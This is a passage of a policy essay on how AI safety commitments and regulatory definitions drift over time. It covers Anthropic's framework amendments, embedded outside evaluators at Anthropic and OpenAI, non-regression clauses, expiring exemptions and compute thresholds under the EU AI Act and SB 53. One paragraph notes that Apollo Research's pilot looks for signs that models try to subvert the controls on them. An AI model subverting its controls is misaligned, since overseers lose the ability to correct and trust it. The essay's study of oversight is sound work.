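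The public sees less under the European system than under California's. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts SB 53's public reports on models with the AI Act's disclosures to regulators. Signatories to the code have to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. California's law lets anyone read the new wording but doesn't require an official to decide whether it is good enough. European officials can make that decision, though few other people can check the wording. A large developer that operates in both places faces both kinds of scrutiny, which is better than either alone.

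### Approval by a board or trust

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not stop the company from lengthening its testing interval, narrowing its promise about insiders or ending its pause commitment. They may have stopped other policy changes that never became public.

Directors are poorly placed to stop management from loosening a commitment, because they hear the case for the change from management and are also responsible for the company's commercial survival. The Trust could act more independently if it had a veto over amendments, as it already does over some Risk Reports, but trustees would still depend on the company for information. Outside evaluators could help reduce that dependence.

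### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

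Outside evaluators can detect when a company quietly reinterprets a commitment, which changelogs don't record. METR did something close to this in November, when it found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December, and says the access is not "employee-like". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms of Apollo's agreement.

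| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | It can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | It can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
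| May the evaluator say that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because OpenAI may use its strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority will see them. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

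In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

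Altman's promise is a small example of a changed definition. He promised employee-like access on 12 September, and 65 days later OpenAI announced "embedded assessments" without mentioning his pledge. Mowshowitz noticed the omission but welcomed the programme and hoped it would lead to what Altman had originally promised. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so this may turn out to be a delay rather than a changed definition.

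Giving outside reviewers more access doesn't automatically mean the public learns more. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, but the researchers had seen only the internal version of one report. Two weeks later, METR published its study of automated research under the better terms. It had seen far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

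A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and might help other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a real reason for secrecy here, but even a parliament has to take METR's word for what the evidence shows.

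That depends heavily on METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

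Gyges wrote this a month before METR's team started. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models might have crossed a threshold, which a captured evaluator would not do. The point about authority still holds, because a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time and harm only its own reputation.

Money could become a bigger threat to evaluators' independence than friendship. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, though it acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. A firm with a business of that size that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason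 to avoid upsetting the developer. If a regulator paid evaluators from a levy on all developers, they would depend less on the goodwill of any one developer.

### Clauses that forbid going backwards

Environmental law has a more direct device, the non-regression clause, which forbids lowering an existing level of protection. France added one to its environmental code in 2016. It allows only constant improvement in protection, taking account of current scientific and technical knowledge.

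In December 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, applied the clause to a changed definition. It struck down parts of a government decree that exempted some smaller motor-racing tracks and leisure facilities from any environmental assessment. The decree had narrowed the list of projects that might need an assessment without changing the assessment itself.

The non-regression clause did not stop parliament from weakening a ban on insecticides. The 2016 law that created the clause also banned neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. When a virus ruined much of the sugar-beet crop in 2020, parliament voted to allow exemptions until July 2023, and the Constitutional Council upheld the law. Non-regression is a principle of ordinary French law, so it binds ministers who write decrees but not parliament when it passes a new statute. The exemptions ended a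 few months early because the EU's Court of Justice, which French politicians could not overrule, decided in January 2023 that governments may not grant them.

Such a clause in an AI law would limit the officials who write the law's detailed rules, such as Colorado's attorney general, but it would not have stopped Colorado's legislature from repealing the 2024 act. In a company's framework, the clause would last only until the board deleted it. A court might also well decide that a duty that has not started yet is not part of the existing level of protection, and then the clause would not apply to the delays in Colorado and the EU.

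### Exemptions that expire

The EU's 2011 directive on hazardous substances in electrical equipment is a good example of this approach. It bans lead, mercury and several other substances but allows exemptions for particular uses, in most cases for up to five years. To keep an exemption, a manufacturer has to apply again and supply evidence that no good substitute exists.

In the simple model, a five-year exemption with a 50% chance of renewal each time it expires lasts ten years on average. An open-ended exemption that lawmakers have a 4% chance of reversing each year lasts 25 years on average. The five-year exemption would need an 80% chance of renewal to last as long.

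The directive also shows how the device can fail. If a manufacturer applies for renewal on time, its exemption stays valid until the Commission decides. Exemptions for mercury in common fluorescent lamps were due to end in July 2016. The Commission did not settle the applications until December 2021, and most of the lamps came off the market in 2023, about seven years late, although nobody had voted for an extension of that length.

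Exemptions therefore have to lapse by default when the Commission misses its deadline. Under that rule, manufacturers would have pressed for a quick decision, though some might have lost a justified exemption because an official was slow. American budgeting has the same weakness. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, complains that federal programmes often keep receiving money after the law authorising them has expired.

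An expiry date would suit the EU AI Act's narrower definition of "safety component", or an AI company's decision to exclude some insiders from its security promise. When the date arrived, anyone who wanted to keep the change would have to defend it again, with several years of evidence.

### What goes wrong if nobody can change a definition

All of these devices make rules more rigid, which is the best argument against them in a field that moves as fast as AI. A definition that nobody updates can drift away from what it was meant to cover.

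Rigid texts also encourage reinterpretation, the least visible kind of change. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, examines laws that are very hard to amend, such as the United States Constitution. When people can't change the words, they seek change through interpretation, in which the public has little part. Merrill thinks judges should read such texts in a way that discourages this and pushes people towards ordinary legislation. A company that could not amend its framework would still interpret it, and would have a strong incentive to stretch the wording. Whatever the merits of Anthropic's amendments, the company published them openly, so critics could quote them.

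Some changes that loosen a rule are justified. If a non-regression clause had forced the CFTC to let its swap-dealer threshold fall to $3 billion, small dealers would have paid to register for almost no gain in coverage. A developer that knows it can never loosen a promise will also make fewer promises, which is Scheffler's trade-off between enacting a rule and making it last.

### Updating the compute thresholds

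The computing power used to train a model roughly indicates what the model can do, and both the EU and California use it to decide which models their rules cover. Using it this way is a good test of whether a rule can be open to correction without being easy to weaken.

Over time, a fixed threshold for computing power becomes too high for some models and too low for others. In Anthropic's illustration, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the computing power that developers use triples. After about 2.1 years, developers can build a model as capable as one at the threshold with a tenth of the computing power, so the rule misses it. Over the same period, the largest training runs become ten times as big, so the rule also starts to cover models far behind the leaders.

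Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as algorithms improve, but if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it has to rise. Someone who wants to weaken the rule can therefore make a respectable technical case for raising the threshold, and may sincerely believe it.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
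|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, which gets yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology |
| Purpose of an update | To reflect the state of the art, including more efficient algorithms and hardware | To keep covering models and developers at the frontier |
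| Can the rule reach a model below the threshold? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No |
| Can a model above it escape? | Yes, if the developer shows that it poses no systemic risk | No |

The California Legislature set 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the department's first recommendations. These will be public, and changing the threshold still requires a vote, so nobody can move it quietly. But the threshold could become outdated, because the legislature can ignore the department's advice for years. The act also requires the department to focus on frontier models, which will usually mean recommending a higher threshold. A model that was frightening in 2026 could fall outside the law by 2029 because better ones exist, even though it would be just as dangerous to the public.

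The Commission can act faster because it doesn't have to pass a new law, but a future Commission under pressure from industry could raise the threshold as easily as the present one could lower it. The EU has less need to change the threshold, though, because it can correct mistakes one model at a time. The Commission can designate a dangerous model built with little computing power, based on its abilities, number of users and other criteria. The developer of a large but harmless model can argue for an exemption, but carries the burden of proof.

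Designation works only if the Commission has enough staff to spot such models and is willing to designate them over their developers' objections. California could copy this approach by letting its Department of Technology add individual models below the threshold, subject to appeal.

Lawmakers could also make thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten. They might let a regulator tighten a threshold at once, but require it to publish its evidence and wait six months before loosening one. The CFTC would have met that requirement in 2018, because it had a full year of trading data and took public comments. A company could adopt a less demanding version by reporting results under both the old and the new wording for a year or two after a change. Readers of Anthropic's August Risk Report would then have known whether its July models met the threshold it had replaced a week earlier, and critics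 would have had to show that the difference mattered.
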